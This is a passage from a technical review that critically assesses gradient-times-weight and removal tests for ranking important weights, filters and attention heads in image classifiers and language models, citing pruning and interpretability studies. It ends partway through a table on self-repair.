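The overall size of the weight gradients can be informative even when their ranking is not. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) use it in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* to judge whether a prediction is likely to be right. Their measure, GradTrust, is based on the idea that a prediction deserves trust if only large changes to the weights would change the predicted class. They construct an artificial target that favours the ten most likely rivals of the predicted class, take the squared difference between the logits and this target, and compute its gradient with respect to the last layer's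 weights. For each class they calculate the variance of the squared gradients across its weights, then divide the largest of these variances by the variances for the likely rivals.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested GradTrust on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 14 networks, checking how well accuracy rose with the trust score. GradTrust ranked in the top two of nine measures for 13 of the networks. For AlexNet it scored 92.1, compared with 72.9 for softmax confidence. The simple margin between the top two classes beat it on several newer networks. GradTrust's scale also differs from network to network, so its values can't be compared across networks.

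The chain rule shows why such a measure cannot show which weights matter. In the last layer, a weight's gradient is its input activation times an error signal that all weights into the same class share. In the worked example, the hidden units output 2 and 1, so the gradients for their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 for every class, whatever the target. When GradTrust divides one class's variance by another's, these activations cancel, leaving only the error signals. The result compares the classes with one another, and it would be the same if the hidden units swapped their activations.

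## Tests that remove weights from image classifiers

To check a gradient-based ranking of an image classifier's weights, researchers set the highest-ranked weights to zero, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen weights, and again with the same number of lowest-ranked weights. If the ranking is informative, removing the top weights should have the largest effect and removing the bottom weights the smallest.

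### What a removal test can show

The important comparison is with random weights because, as with Lo and colleagues' feature maps, a method that only identified inactive weights would still show a difference between its top-ranked and bottom-ranked weights.

The random weights should also come from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. In the Stanford network, gradient times weight gives the 1,000 weights of the second layer much higher scores on average than the 307,200 of the first. If the top 500 weights were all in the second layer, removing them would delete half of that layer, while 500 weights drawn at random from the whole network would include only one or two from it. Removing the top weights would then probably do far more damage than removing the random ones, even if the ranking within the layer were meaningless.

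The test can also fail when contributions with opposite signs cancel. In the worked example with two hidden units, the three largest contributions from output weights sum to zero, so removing all three weights leaves the prediction unchanged. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) distinguishes two rankings of the true effect of removal, one by the signed change in the loss and the other by its absolute size. A test of which weights support a class should use a signed ranking and start with the weights whose removal is expected to lower the confidence most.

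Zeroing a filter can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the information the filter carried. During training, each layer only receives patterns of activity that the complete network produces, so removing a filter may give the next layer an unfamiliar pattern. A fall in confidence is therefore weak evidence by itself that the filter matters to the class. Experimenters can remove weights at random to estimate the general disruption, check whether other classes suffer equally, or alter the weights slightly instead of zeroing them. In networks with batch normalisation, zeroing a filter's weights may not bring its output to zero, because the normalisation layer still subtracts its saved average and adds its learned bias.

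At best, the test shows that the network depends on a group of weights. Some weights in the group may do nothing, and the test can miss weights whose job other weights in the network can also do.

### Comparing the estimates with true removal

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues checked first-order scores one filter at a time. They defined a filter's true importance as the squared change in the loss when they removed the filter. For a single weight w with loss derivative g, the first-order estimate of importance is (g · w)².

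To score a whole filter, one can add the products g · w and square the total, or square each product and then add. If a filter has two weights with products of 0.3 and −0.3, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 0.18. Adding first is the proper first-order estimate for removing the filter. It equals the squared derivative of the loss with respect to a gate on the filter's output, like the one Mozer and Smolensky imagined. But Molchanov and colleagues found that adding first agreed poorly with true importance for large groups of weights, because average gradients approach zero by the end of training. When they scored a filter from its own weights, they squared first.

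They compared these scores with true importance in three networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The first number in each cell is the average correlation within layers, and the second is the correlation for all layers ranked together.

| Score for a filter | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
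| Derivative for a gate placed after batch normalisation | 0.870, 0.965 | 0.974, 0.999 | 0.849, 0.932 |
| Gradient times weight, squared and added up | 0.740, 0.874 | 0.627, 0.983 | 0.836, 0.817 |
| Size of the weights alone | 0.651, 0.587 | 0.603, 0.812 | 0.737, 0.300 |

First-order estimates can therefore be quite accurate in real networks. The gate score came close to the true ranking everywhere, and gradient times weight beat weight size in every comparison. But for VGG-11, gradient times weight scored 0.983 across layers and only 0.627 within them, where it barely beat weight size. Most of its success on that network came from identifying the important layers.

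In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, moving the gate from after a batch normalisation layer to before it cut the correlation for the affected filters from 0.955 to 0.275. The zero-sum rule for batch normalisation in training mode probably explains this drop, since it keeps the gate's derivative close to zero even though shutting the gate completely still removes the signal. Adding second derivatives to the estimate helped only a little, raising the correlation over all layers from 0.924 to 0.957 when the gate was after batch normalisation.

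Molchanov and colleagues also found that scores become outdated as pruning removes filters. When they pruned the same ResNet without retraining, recalculating the scores after each round worked much better than keeping the original ones. This held even when the scores were the exact effects of removing each filter, so the cause is interactions between filters rather than errors in the derivative.

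These correlations concern filters and the average loss over a few thousand images. The estimate for one weight, or for the confidence on one photograph, could be much less accurate.

### Parameter-space saliency

In 2022, Levin, Shu and colleagues published *Where do Models go Wrong?*, an early attempt to explain individual predictions with weight gradients. It deals mainly with mistakes. They score each filter by its average absolute loss derivative, then standardise the score:

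(filter's score on this image − its average score) / standard deviation of its scores,

with the average and standard deviation taken over the ImageNet validation set. Suppose one filter scores 0.05 on an image, with an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its standardised score is −1. Another filter scores only 0.02, but its average is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.002, so its standardised score is 5 and it ranks first.

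Levin and colleagues tested the ranking on all the ImageNet validation images that a 50-layer ResNet misclassified. They removed filters by zeroing the filters' weights and the biases of the associated batch normalisation layers. Removing the top 100 filters, roughly 0.4% of those in the network, cut confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%. Removing 100 random filters cut it by about 7%, and removing the 100 lowest-ranked filters had no effect. Removing about 30 of the top-ranked filters corrected the most mistakes, giving the right class for 12% of the images.

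Confidence in the true class peaked after about 20 filters were removed, with a gain of at most about 1.5 percentage points. Removing more filters lowered it again, presumably because some of the same filters also help the network recognise the object. Most of the confidence that the wrong class lost must have gone to other wrong classes. The top filters evidently contributed to the mistakes, but removing them seldom corrected the prediction.

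The random filters matched the top ones in number, but the paper does not mention matching them by layer. On misclassified images the highest scores are mostly in the deeper layers, so part of the gap between 30% and 7% may come from the choice of layers. The results don't seem to be specific to zeroing, though, since adding a small amount of random noise to the same filters produced similar trends.

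Levin and colleagues also used the scores to find related images. For a given image, they looked for the ten images with the most similar scores across all filters. Of these neighbours, 89.0% were correctly classified when the original image was correctly classified, compared with 10.8% when it was misclassified.

Much of that contrast follows from how the score works. A correctly classified image usually has small loss derivatives, so most of its standardised scores are below zero, while a misclassified image tends to have scores above zero. A similarity measure will therefore separate the two groups even if the individual filters have no meaning.

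The finer groupings are more informative. When the network had mistaken a Great Pyrenees for a kuvasz, another large white dog, the closest neighbours showed the same confusion or its reverse. Many of the photographs in which it had confused beagles and basset hounds were taken from above or left out the legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds. Matching images by their activations in a late layer instead found pictures with a similar layout, most of which the network had classified correctly. The reversed pairs are to be expected, however, because when two classes hold nearly all the probability, the loss derivative is proportional to the derivative of the margin between them, which has the same absolute value whichever class is correct.

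To test whether these neighbours are misclassified for the same reason, Levin and colleagues took a separate training step on each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, changing only a chosen set of filters. Updating the top 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the image as often as updating the whole network. They then checked each image's ten nearest neighbours among the misclassified images in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set. Updating the top filters corrected more of these neighbours than updating random or bottom-ranked filters, even after they rescaled the gradients to make the updates comparable. Still, the targeted updates corrected well under half of the neighbours on average and introduced new errors.

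They also traced filters back to the pixels that most affected their scores. In one photograph of a great white shark that the network had mistaken for a killer whale, these pixels for the top ten filters included a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone didn't correct the prediction, but covering all the areas that most affected the scores did. Pasting the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

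The scores are computed from the loss, so on a misclassified image they measure what would change the confidence in the correct class, and only indirectly what produced the confidence in the wrong class. Removing the highest-scoring filters also lowered confidence on correctly classified images, but nearly all the evidence for the method comes from misclassified ones.

### SNIP and the shuffling test

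SNIP applies gradient times weight to a network that hasn't learned anything yet. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put a gate like Mozer and Smolensky's on each connection and differentiated the loss L with respect to it. The connection sensitivity of weight j is

s_j = |w_j · ∂L/∂w_j| / Σ_k |w_k · ∂L/∂w_k|.

The denominator makes the scores add up to 1 without changing their order. Lee and colleagues calculated the scores from a single batch of 100 or 128 images, kept the highest-scoring weights and trained the network that remained. The smaller network reached almost the same accuracy as the full network with a small fraction of the weights. Lee and colleagues argued that the surviving connections were relevant to the task.

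Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested whether it matters which weights SNIP removes within each layer. They used SNIP to set how many weights to remove from each layer, but chose which ones at random. These networks trained to the same accuracy as networks pruned with SNIP's own selection, or better. Giving the surviving weights new random starting values did not reduce accuracy either. SNIP had found good proportions for the layers, but its selection of weights within each layer did not improve accuracy.

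SNIP generally beat random pruning across the whole network, and accuracy fell when Frankle and colleagues reversed its ranking and removed the highest-scoring weights. But both comparisons also changed how many weights each layer lost, so neither shows that the scores pick out the right weights within a layer.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, also found no loss of accuracy when they rearranged the surviving connections within layers. Pruned networks performed just as well after normal training when SNIP's scores were calculated from scrambled images with random labels. A 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 93.70% accuracy without pruning and 93.65% after SNIP removed 90% of the weights. Removing 90% at random, with simple proportions for each layer that Su and colleagues had set without using any data, gave 93.77%.

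Singh and Liu (2021) offer a partial explanation in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* Shuffling the surviving weights or drawing new starting values hardly changes their distribution in each layer, so training begins from a statistically similar network. Shuffling does hurt some newer methods. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), a method that searches for a good subnetwork consistently did better than its own shuffled versions on a 20-layer ResNet, especially when few weights remained.

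Gradient times weight can still be useful for explaining a trained classifier, despite the shuffling results. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP's score later in training, the pruned networks became more accurate, and shuffling reduced their accuracy by more. It's unsurprising that single weights were interchangeable in a random network, since it has no learned predictions for particular weights to support. But the results show that a ranking can look successful just because it chooses the right layers.

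Retraining a network after removing weights makes these tests harder to interpret, because the remaining weights can compensate for the missing ones. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found no significant relationship between the first-order scores of removed weights and accuracy after retraining (rank correlation 0.046, p = 0.39). Accuracy after retraining is therefore poor evidence about which weights drove the network's predictions before retraining.

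### Scores for one feature or one class

A removal test can also keep only the top-ranked weights and check what still works. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) did this without retraining in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They differentiated the output of a single filter inside the network to find the earlier weights that produce it. They scored kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one feature map to one filter. One of their scores averages |w · ∂f/∂w| over the weights in a kernel, where f is the filter's output. This is SNIP's score with f in place of the loss.

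One study chose 60 random filters in each of several ImageNet networks and scored the kernels in earlier layers on 2,000 images. It then kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and measured how well each filter's output correlated with its original output. SNIP's score and two related gradient scores preserved the features better than choosing kernels by weight size or at random. Unlike the gradient, weight size doesn't distinguish large weights that matter for a given feature from those that matter only for others.

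In one case, Hamblin and colleagues reduced the 12,864 kernels leading to a filter in AlexNet to 13, and the output still correlated closely with the original. Other features degraded quickly as they removed kernels. They found the 13-kernel circuit with a score that multiplies a kernel's output, instead of its weights, by the gradient. The same method can use a single image or a group of similar images, which gives even smaller circuits for particular responses.

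Correlation is a lenient measure here, because a circuit that produced a tenth of the original output on every image would score a perfect 1, although it might have little influence on the layers above. Hamblin and colleagues also used the same 2,000 images to choose the kernels and to test them. One could apply their method to a class logit, but they tested features inside the network, so their results don't show how few weights a class prediction needs.

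Payne and colleagues address more directly which individual weights matter for a class. They average each weight's gradient over a set of inputs and over random parameter values near the trained ones. This resembles integrated gradients, but it uses a neighbourhood of adjustable size around the trained weights instead of a path from a baseline. A related score uses the variance of the gradients instead of their average.

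Tests with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer ResNet on ImageNet removed the same share of parameters from every layer except the last. The top-ranked parameters and the random ones used for comparison were therefore spread across the layers in the same way. Performance fell faster when parameters were removed in order of average gradient or gradient variance than when they were removed at random. This held for all three neighbourhood sizes tested. Another score, stability, found important parameters with a large neighbourhood and unimportant ones with a small neighbourhood, so neighbourhood size can completely change what a score measures.

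They then restricted the inputs to one CIFAR-10 class. Removing the top-ranked parameters reduced the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, to zero for that class. The score over the whole data set stayed at about 0.60. This is good evidence that gradients can find weights that one class depends on more than others do. However, the effect may usually be less selective, since these were the two most selective results from a larger set of experiments.

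### Two studies from 2026

Janik and Byra (2026), in *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification*, use almost the same formula in an unusual setting. They store each photograph as a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. A second network then classifies the photograph by reading the first network's weights. Their method, Grad-CAG, scores each of those weights φ_j for class i as

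|φ_j · ∂c_i/∂φ_j|,

where c_i is the logit the classifier gives to class i.

Janik and Byra removed weights from the stored image and measured how well it could still reproduce the photograph. Removing the highest-scoring weights quickly ruined the picture. Removing the lowest-scoring ones did about as much damage as random removal at first, but once more than about 40% of the weights were gone, it preserved the picture better than removing the smallest weights. They also turned the changes in the picture into heatmaps. On 200 photographs with hand-drawn outlines, the brightest point fell on the object 35% of the time, compared with 22% when they chose weights by size and 15% when they chose them at random. Some maps for the tench, a freshwater fish, highlighted the surrounding fishing net, which often appears in photographs of that class.

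Grad-CAG ranks weights that the classifier takes as input. The equivalent in an ordinary classifier would be ranking pixels, so the results provide almost no evidence about ranking the classifier's own weights. The removal test also measured picture quality, and a weight can be essential to the picture without affecting the class. In addition, the classifier's input is how far each weight has moved from a shared starting value, so setting a weight to zero usually introduces a new signal instead of removing one.

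In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked a classifier's individual weights by absolute value, although the title refers to neurons. They used a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, and ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. In one experiment, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth that affected accuracy most. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%.

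The true overlap may be higher, because removing one weight from a large network hardly affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values, while an 18-layer ResNet has millions of weights. Most weights must therefore tie, which makes much of the ranking random. They acknowledge that this comparison is most reliable for LeNet. Measuring the margin or the loss instead of accuracy would break many of the ties.

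The largest weights, as a group, strongly affected accuracy. In the 18-layer ResNet, adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Chen and colleagues also permanently removed groups of weights and retrained the rest. The ResNets did not recover after losing the largest tenth, and most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

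That band could be important because of where its weights are. The first layer of a standard 18-layer ResNet holds less than 0.1% of the network's weights, and layers with few inputs often start with larger weights. If many of the largest weights are in that layer, removing them could cut off much of the information from the image. Chen and colleagues' comparison can't test this because they drew their random weights from the whole network. Shuffling the removals within each layer, as in the SNIP controls, would test it.

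The low overlap is further evidence against using a weight's size to measure its importance, which rescaling symmetry already makes doubtful. It doesn't show that gradient rankings do better, because Chen and colleagues didn't calculate any gradient scores. They also measured importance by accuracy over a whole test set, and a weight that barely affects that average could still be essential to the prediction for one photograph.

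## Tests that remove weights from language models

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of words and pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes a logit for every token and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The formulas for class confidence therefore apply unchanged. For example, given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", one can differentiate the probability that "Mary" comes next, or the margin of "Mary" over "John", with respect to every weight in the model.

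Many answers take more than one token. The log-probability of such an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its derivative is the sum of their derivatives. The model also uses the same weights at every position in the text, so the derivative for one weight is a sum over positions, as it is for a convolutional filter.

Removing each weight in turn is impractical in a language model with billions of weights, so researchers remove selected groups of weights or score larger components such as attention heads. Removing a single weight usually changes the model's output so little that rounding errors can hide the effect.

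### Zeroing 1,500 weights out of 3 billion

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, used gradient times weight to find weights that a language model can't work without. Their score for weight θ_i is

WAG_i = −θ_i · ∂ℓ/∂θ_i,

where ℓ is the loss. This is the first-order estimate of how much setting the weight to zero would raise the loss. A negative score predicts that removing the weight would lower the loss.

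Datta and colleagues also prove that small percentage changes of a given total size raise the loss most when each weight's percentage change is proportional to minus its score. For example, if two weights score 3 and 4, the worst change of total size 1% lowers them by 0.6% and 0.8%, which raises the loss by 0.05. The theorem covers only small changes, so experiments are needed to test whether the scores also predict the effect of removing weights.

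Datta and colleagues tested LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, open models with roughly 3, 4 and 12 billion weights. They trained the models further on coding, school mathematics and everyday reasoning, and computed the scores from each task's evaluation set. They then ranked the weights from all the attention and feed-forward layers together by score, set those with the most extreme scores to zero and had the model generate answers.

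Removing about 1,500 weights (0.5 per million) from LLaMA3.2-3B brought its results near zero on most of the tasks. The other two models collapsed or began to collapse by the time 2 weights per million were removed. Removing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or size alone did not cause consistent collapse.

The comparison shows that the product carries information that neither factor has alone, but not how precisely it identifies individual weights. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, and the weights chosen by gradient or size may have been elsewhere. Random weights would be too easy a comparison, because removing 1,500 random weights out of 3 billion would almost certainly do nothing. A harder test would draw the comparison weights from the same rows and columns of the same matrices as the selected weights, since a few rows or columns may carry unusually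 large signals.

The signs of the scores also didn't predict the effect of removing weights. Removing those with the most negative scores should have lowered the loss, but it also caused collapse. One possible reason is that the loss curves upwards. Suppose every margin between the correct token and its only rival starts at 0, and removing a group of weights raises the margin by 12 on half the predictions and lowers it by 10 on the other half. The first-order estimate is that the average loss falls by 0.5, but it actually rises by about 4.3, because the loss can fall by at most 0.7 on the first half but rises by 9.3 on the second. A large absolute score may thus be a good indication that removing a group of weights will change the loss a lot, even when the sign is a poor guide to the direction.

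### Weights that every answer needs

Datta and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B how much each person gets if Greg and his three younger siblings split $20. The intact model answered $5. After they removed the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute scores, it repeated "Greg" over and over. When they instead removed the 8,000 weights with the most negative scores, it still wrote fluently but left Greg out and divided the money by three. On a coding problem, with 4,000 weights removed, it repeated the description of a function without writing the function.

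Removing these weights left the model able only to repeat "Greg", so it could no longer give any answer. This shows that the model needs the weights to function, but not that they favoured "5" over another number. To find weights that favour one answer, one would take the gradient of the difference between that answer's score and a rival's, remove the highest-ranked weights, and check that the model can still give other answers.

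Other work has found similar fragility without using gradient times weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) zeroed a few weights that earlier research had identified as critical, and measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, and three other models also collapsed. Zeroing weights chosen by size in five further models had no measurable effect, so size alone does not make a weight critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) ruined a model with 72 billion parameters by silencing three neurons, which are units of the feed-forward layers.

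Without the removed weights, OLMo-7B was thousands of times worse at predicting text, but its accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The weights were essential for producing text, but the model could often still rank the correct option above the others without them.

Scoring weights separately for each kind of text is a step towards a more selective ranking. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) trained models further on Chinese, English and French. For each language, it scored each weight by multiplying its size by the sum of its absolute gradients over the training steps. Comparing the scores could help separate weights that matter for one language from those that matter for all three, but absolute gradients can't show which answer a weight favours.

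Datta and colleagues applied their own score to four practical problems:

- **Allocating experts.** Some language models have several parallel subnetworks, called experts, in each layer. Giving more experts to layers with high-ranking weights raised average accuracy from 60.8% for the best existing allocation to 61.9% on LLaMA3.2-3B, and from 83.3% to 84.4% on Gemma3-12B. The winning version of the score used the most negative values for the first model and absolute values for the second. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the absolute version did slightly worse than the best existing allocation.
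- **Unlearning.** To make a model forget selected facts, they updated only the 75% of layers that ranked highest. Compared with updating every layer, this improved one measure of forgetting by 14.5% on average, preserved other abilities slightly better and ran about 1.9 times as fast.
- **Quantization.** Storing weights with fewer bits saves memory but adds rounding errors. They kept the highest-ranked 5% or 10% of weight groups at 16 bits and stored the rest at 4. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved 35.2% of coding problems on average, compared with 34.8% using the score from Optimal Brain Surgeon and 29.2% with random groups. For Gemma3-12B, the range from random groups to their score was only 52.3% to 53.3%.
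- **Editing facts.** Using the score to choose which layer to edit improved an overall measure of success by 3.4% on average over a standard method. It did slightly worse for one of the eight combinations of model and data set.

All four applications used the scores of single weights to rank whole layers or groups of weights. The gains suggest that the scores are useful at that level, but they don't show whether the highest-ranked individual weight matters more than its neighbours.

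### Gradient size compared with the effect of removal

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared complete rankings instead of only their extremes. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each transformer had 20 components: four attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of four layers.

For each component, Ye took the overall size of the loss gradient for its weights, adjusted for the number of weights, and averaged it over 50 batches of test data. For attention heads, Ye left out the query and key weights. Ye measured a component's true importance by how much accuracy fell when its average output replaced its actual output. Ye repeated the comparison between the two measures with networks trained from up to ten random starting points.

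The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing lists but only 0.27 for sorting them. For sorting, the correlations in individual networks ranged from −0.18 to 0.64, so gradient size was a fairly good guide in some networks and slightly misleading in others. Setting the outputs to zero instead of to their averages gave similar correlations, 0.73 for reversing and 0.34 for sorting.

On the sorting task, gradients tended to overrate attention heads in the second layer and underrate those in the last. The average gradient was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last, so some of the error came from comparing components across layers. Ye also reports that particular heads played the same role in most of the networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. About half of all second-layer heads were overrated, so it isn't surprising that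 particular ones were overrated in six networks out of ten.

Removing underrated components should lower accuracy more than removing overrated ones. For reversing lists, removing underrated components lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 10 for overrated ones. But for sorting, accuracy fell by 14 points with underrated components removed and 25 with overrated ones removed. Ye explains this by redundancy. Removing the overrated components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points each, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

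Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict. But 3.1 is the average effect of removing one component, and the joint test removed several, so the joint effect must be less than 14 times the sum of the individual effects. The results still suggest that gradients correctly identified some important components that individual tests missed. In one network, removing the overrated components one at a time did no harm on average, but removing them all together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero.

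The low correlation may not hold for every gradient ranking, for two further reasons. First, Ye measured the raw gradient, which depends on the scale of the weights, rather than gradient times weight. Second, the loss gradient is largest where a network makes mistakes, and these networks got many of the test lists wrong. Their gradients therefore partly show which weights would correct the errors, while the drop in accuracy after removing components shows which ones the correct answers depend on. Ye did not test pretrained language models.

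### When the effect of removal is itself hard to measure

A gradient ranking can match the true effects of removing weights only if those effects are stable enough to rank. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) examined this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two of the models had about 1.5 billion parameters and two had about 7 billion.

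Mishra scored each attention head without gradients, by replacing its output with its average output and measuring the rise in loss. The loss can be measured on different tokens. The final answer usually already appears in the model's reasoning, so the model only has to copy it. The loss on the answer was therefore between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which left almost nothing for ablation to change. Deleting the reasoning raised that loss by 1.2 to 1.7.

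Mishra removed the lowest-scoring 40 or 44 of the 336 heads in the two smaller models. Accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when the scores came from the final answer than when they came from the reasoning. The two larger models gave no clear result, with differences of −1.1 and 20.5 points and wide margins of error.

Saturation may not be the whole explanation. As a control, Mishra scored the heads on the final answer with the reasoning deleted, so that the answer was no longer easy to predict. Pruning with these scores was about as bad, with results 27.6 and 35.9 points below those from pruning with the reasoning-based scores. A simpler reason may be that the model has to write its reasoning before it can answer, so it needs the heads that help write it. Anyone ranking weights for a long answer must also choose whether to score only the last token or the text before it as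 well, because the derivative for the last token leaves out much of what produced the answer.

Single neurons were harder to rank than heads. The smaller reasoning-trained model has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers, and the median effect of one neuron on the loss was 0.000024. Disturbances the size of rounding errors changed the loss by about 0.0001, about four times as much. Mishra split the data in half and ranked the neurons on each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. For larger groups it stayed above 0.8.

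The effects of removing single neurons also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the individual effects summed to a decrease in all 50. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel.

Mishra estimated neuron effects with attribution patching, which uses gradients, so the neuron results do not separate interactions between neurons from errors in the estimates. The method's ranking of single neurons had a correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation. All 50 sums were negative, but about half would be positive if the individual scores were pure noise. This suggests either a real interaction between neurons or an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction.

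Most single weights should affect the loss even less than a whole neuron does. Backpropagation can still give each weight a precise-looking score because it doesn't subtract two nearly equal losses. But ablation can't check that score if removing the weight changes the loss by less than the rounding error. Removing the top 100 or 1,000 weights together is a more realistic test, though it reveals little about their order within the group.

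Mishra also looked for neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance for other text from its importance for reasoning. Removing the top 1% by this difference raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% without the subtraction and less than 0.1 for random neurons. So in this model, the neurons most important for reasoning were largely ones that were important in general.

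### What sparsity changes

Single weights are easier to study in weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained to keep most of their weights at exactly zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they could describe when each remaining weight matters. They studied two sparse models, in which 98% to 99% of the weights are zero, and two ordinary dense ones.

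Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set each weight to zero in turn and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this restored most of the lost performance, and keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply restored very little. They also rejected rules that covered more than half of the text, and tested the rest on ten new samples.

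By this standard, they could reliably explain 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. They could reliably explain about a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects. One neuron in a model trained on code responded to numbers and had only nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguished, for example, one-digit numbers from two-digit and three-digit numbers.

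These results are compatible with Mishra's because sparsity makes the effects of single weights large enough to measure. When a neuron has only nine inputs, each one must contribute noticeably to its output. The sparse models had many weights whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001, while the dense models had almost none. In an ordinary model, the same computation may be spread over thousands of weights, each with an effect too small or too mixed to describe.

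The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used ablation throughout, so their work also doesn't show that gradients would rank the weights correctly. Their sparse models are a good place to test this, because ablating a single weight in them gives repeatable results. But these models are small and specially trained, so a method that works on them could still fail on an ordinary language model.

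Another approach is to rewrite an ordinary model in terms that might be sparser. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated 331 million virtual weights by multiplying several of the model's matrices together. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one meaningful unit on another, such as the effect of the current token "IN" on the logit for "E" as the next token.

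Many virtual weights are side effects of compression. The model represents 4,096 tokens with vectors of 256 numbers, so the vectors overlap, and strengthening one connection also changes others. For example, the largest virtual weight from "IN" supports "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

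Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight in two ways, neither of which is a raw gradient. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much removing it changes the model's probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that connects a source with activation s to the logit of token j, effectiveness is

½ · w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j).

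The product ws is the gradient of the logit times the weight. This score averages the square of ws and counts a prediction more when token j is neither very likely nor very unlikely. For weights that lead into the model's internal features, Turner and colleagues recalculated whether the feature would switch on or off after removing a weight. A derivative would have given a score of zero to any weight that was keeping a feature off.

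A virtual weight's size didn't reliably indicate whether it was helpful. Ranking by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list for "IN" and "E", the correct ending of "ACETYLCHOLINE", up to second place. In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, while some of those with medium effectiveness were helpful and others harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01.

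The rewritten model was still far from sparse. In a larger random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, which implies more than 150 million helpful ones in a one-layer model. Measuring whether a weight was helpful took about a billion tokens of text, because most weights helped with some tokens and hurt with others. A ranking by average effect can therefore hide what a weight does for one prediction, even if the scores are accurate. One also cannot remove a single virtual weight by editing one of the model's original weights, so a ranking of virtual weights does not rank weights one could edit.

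### Self-repair

Removing part of a language model can also have little effect because other parts compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary". Removing all three reduces the 2.57 margin of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight other heads act as backups. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

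Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect as a useless unit. The earlier example of a main weight and its backup has the same structure. Gong and colleagues then tested how well different scores find the eight backups among 141 heads. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

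| Score for each head | State of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
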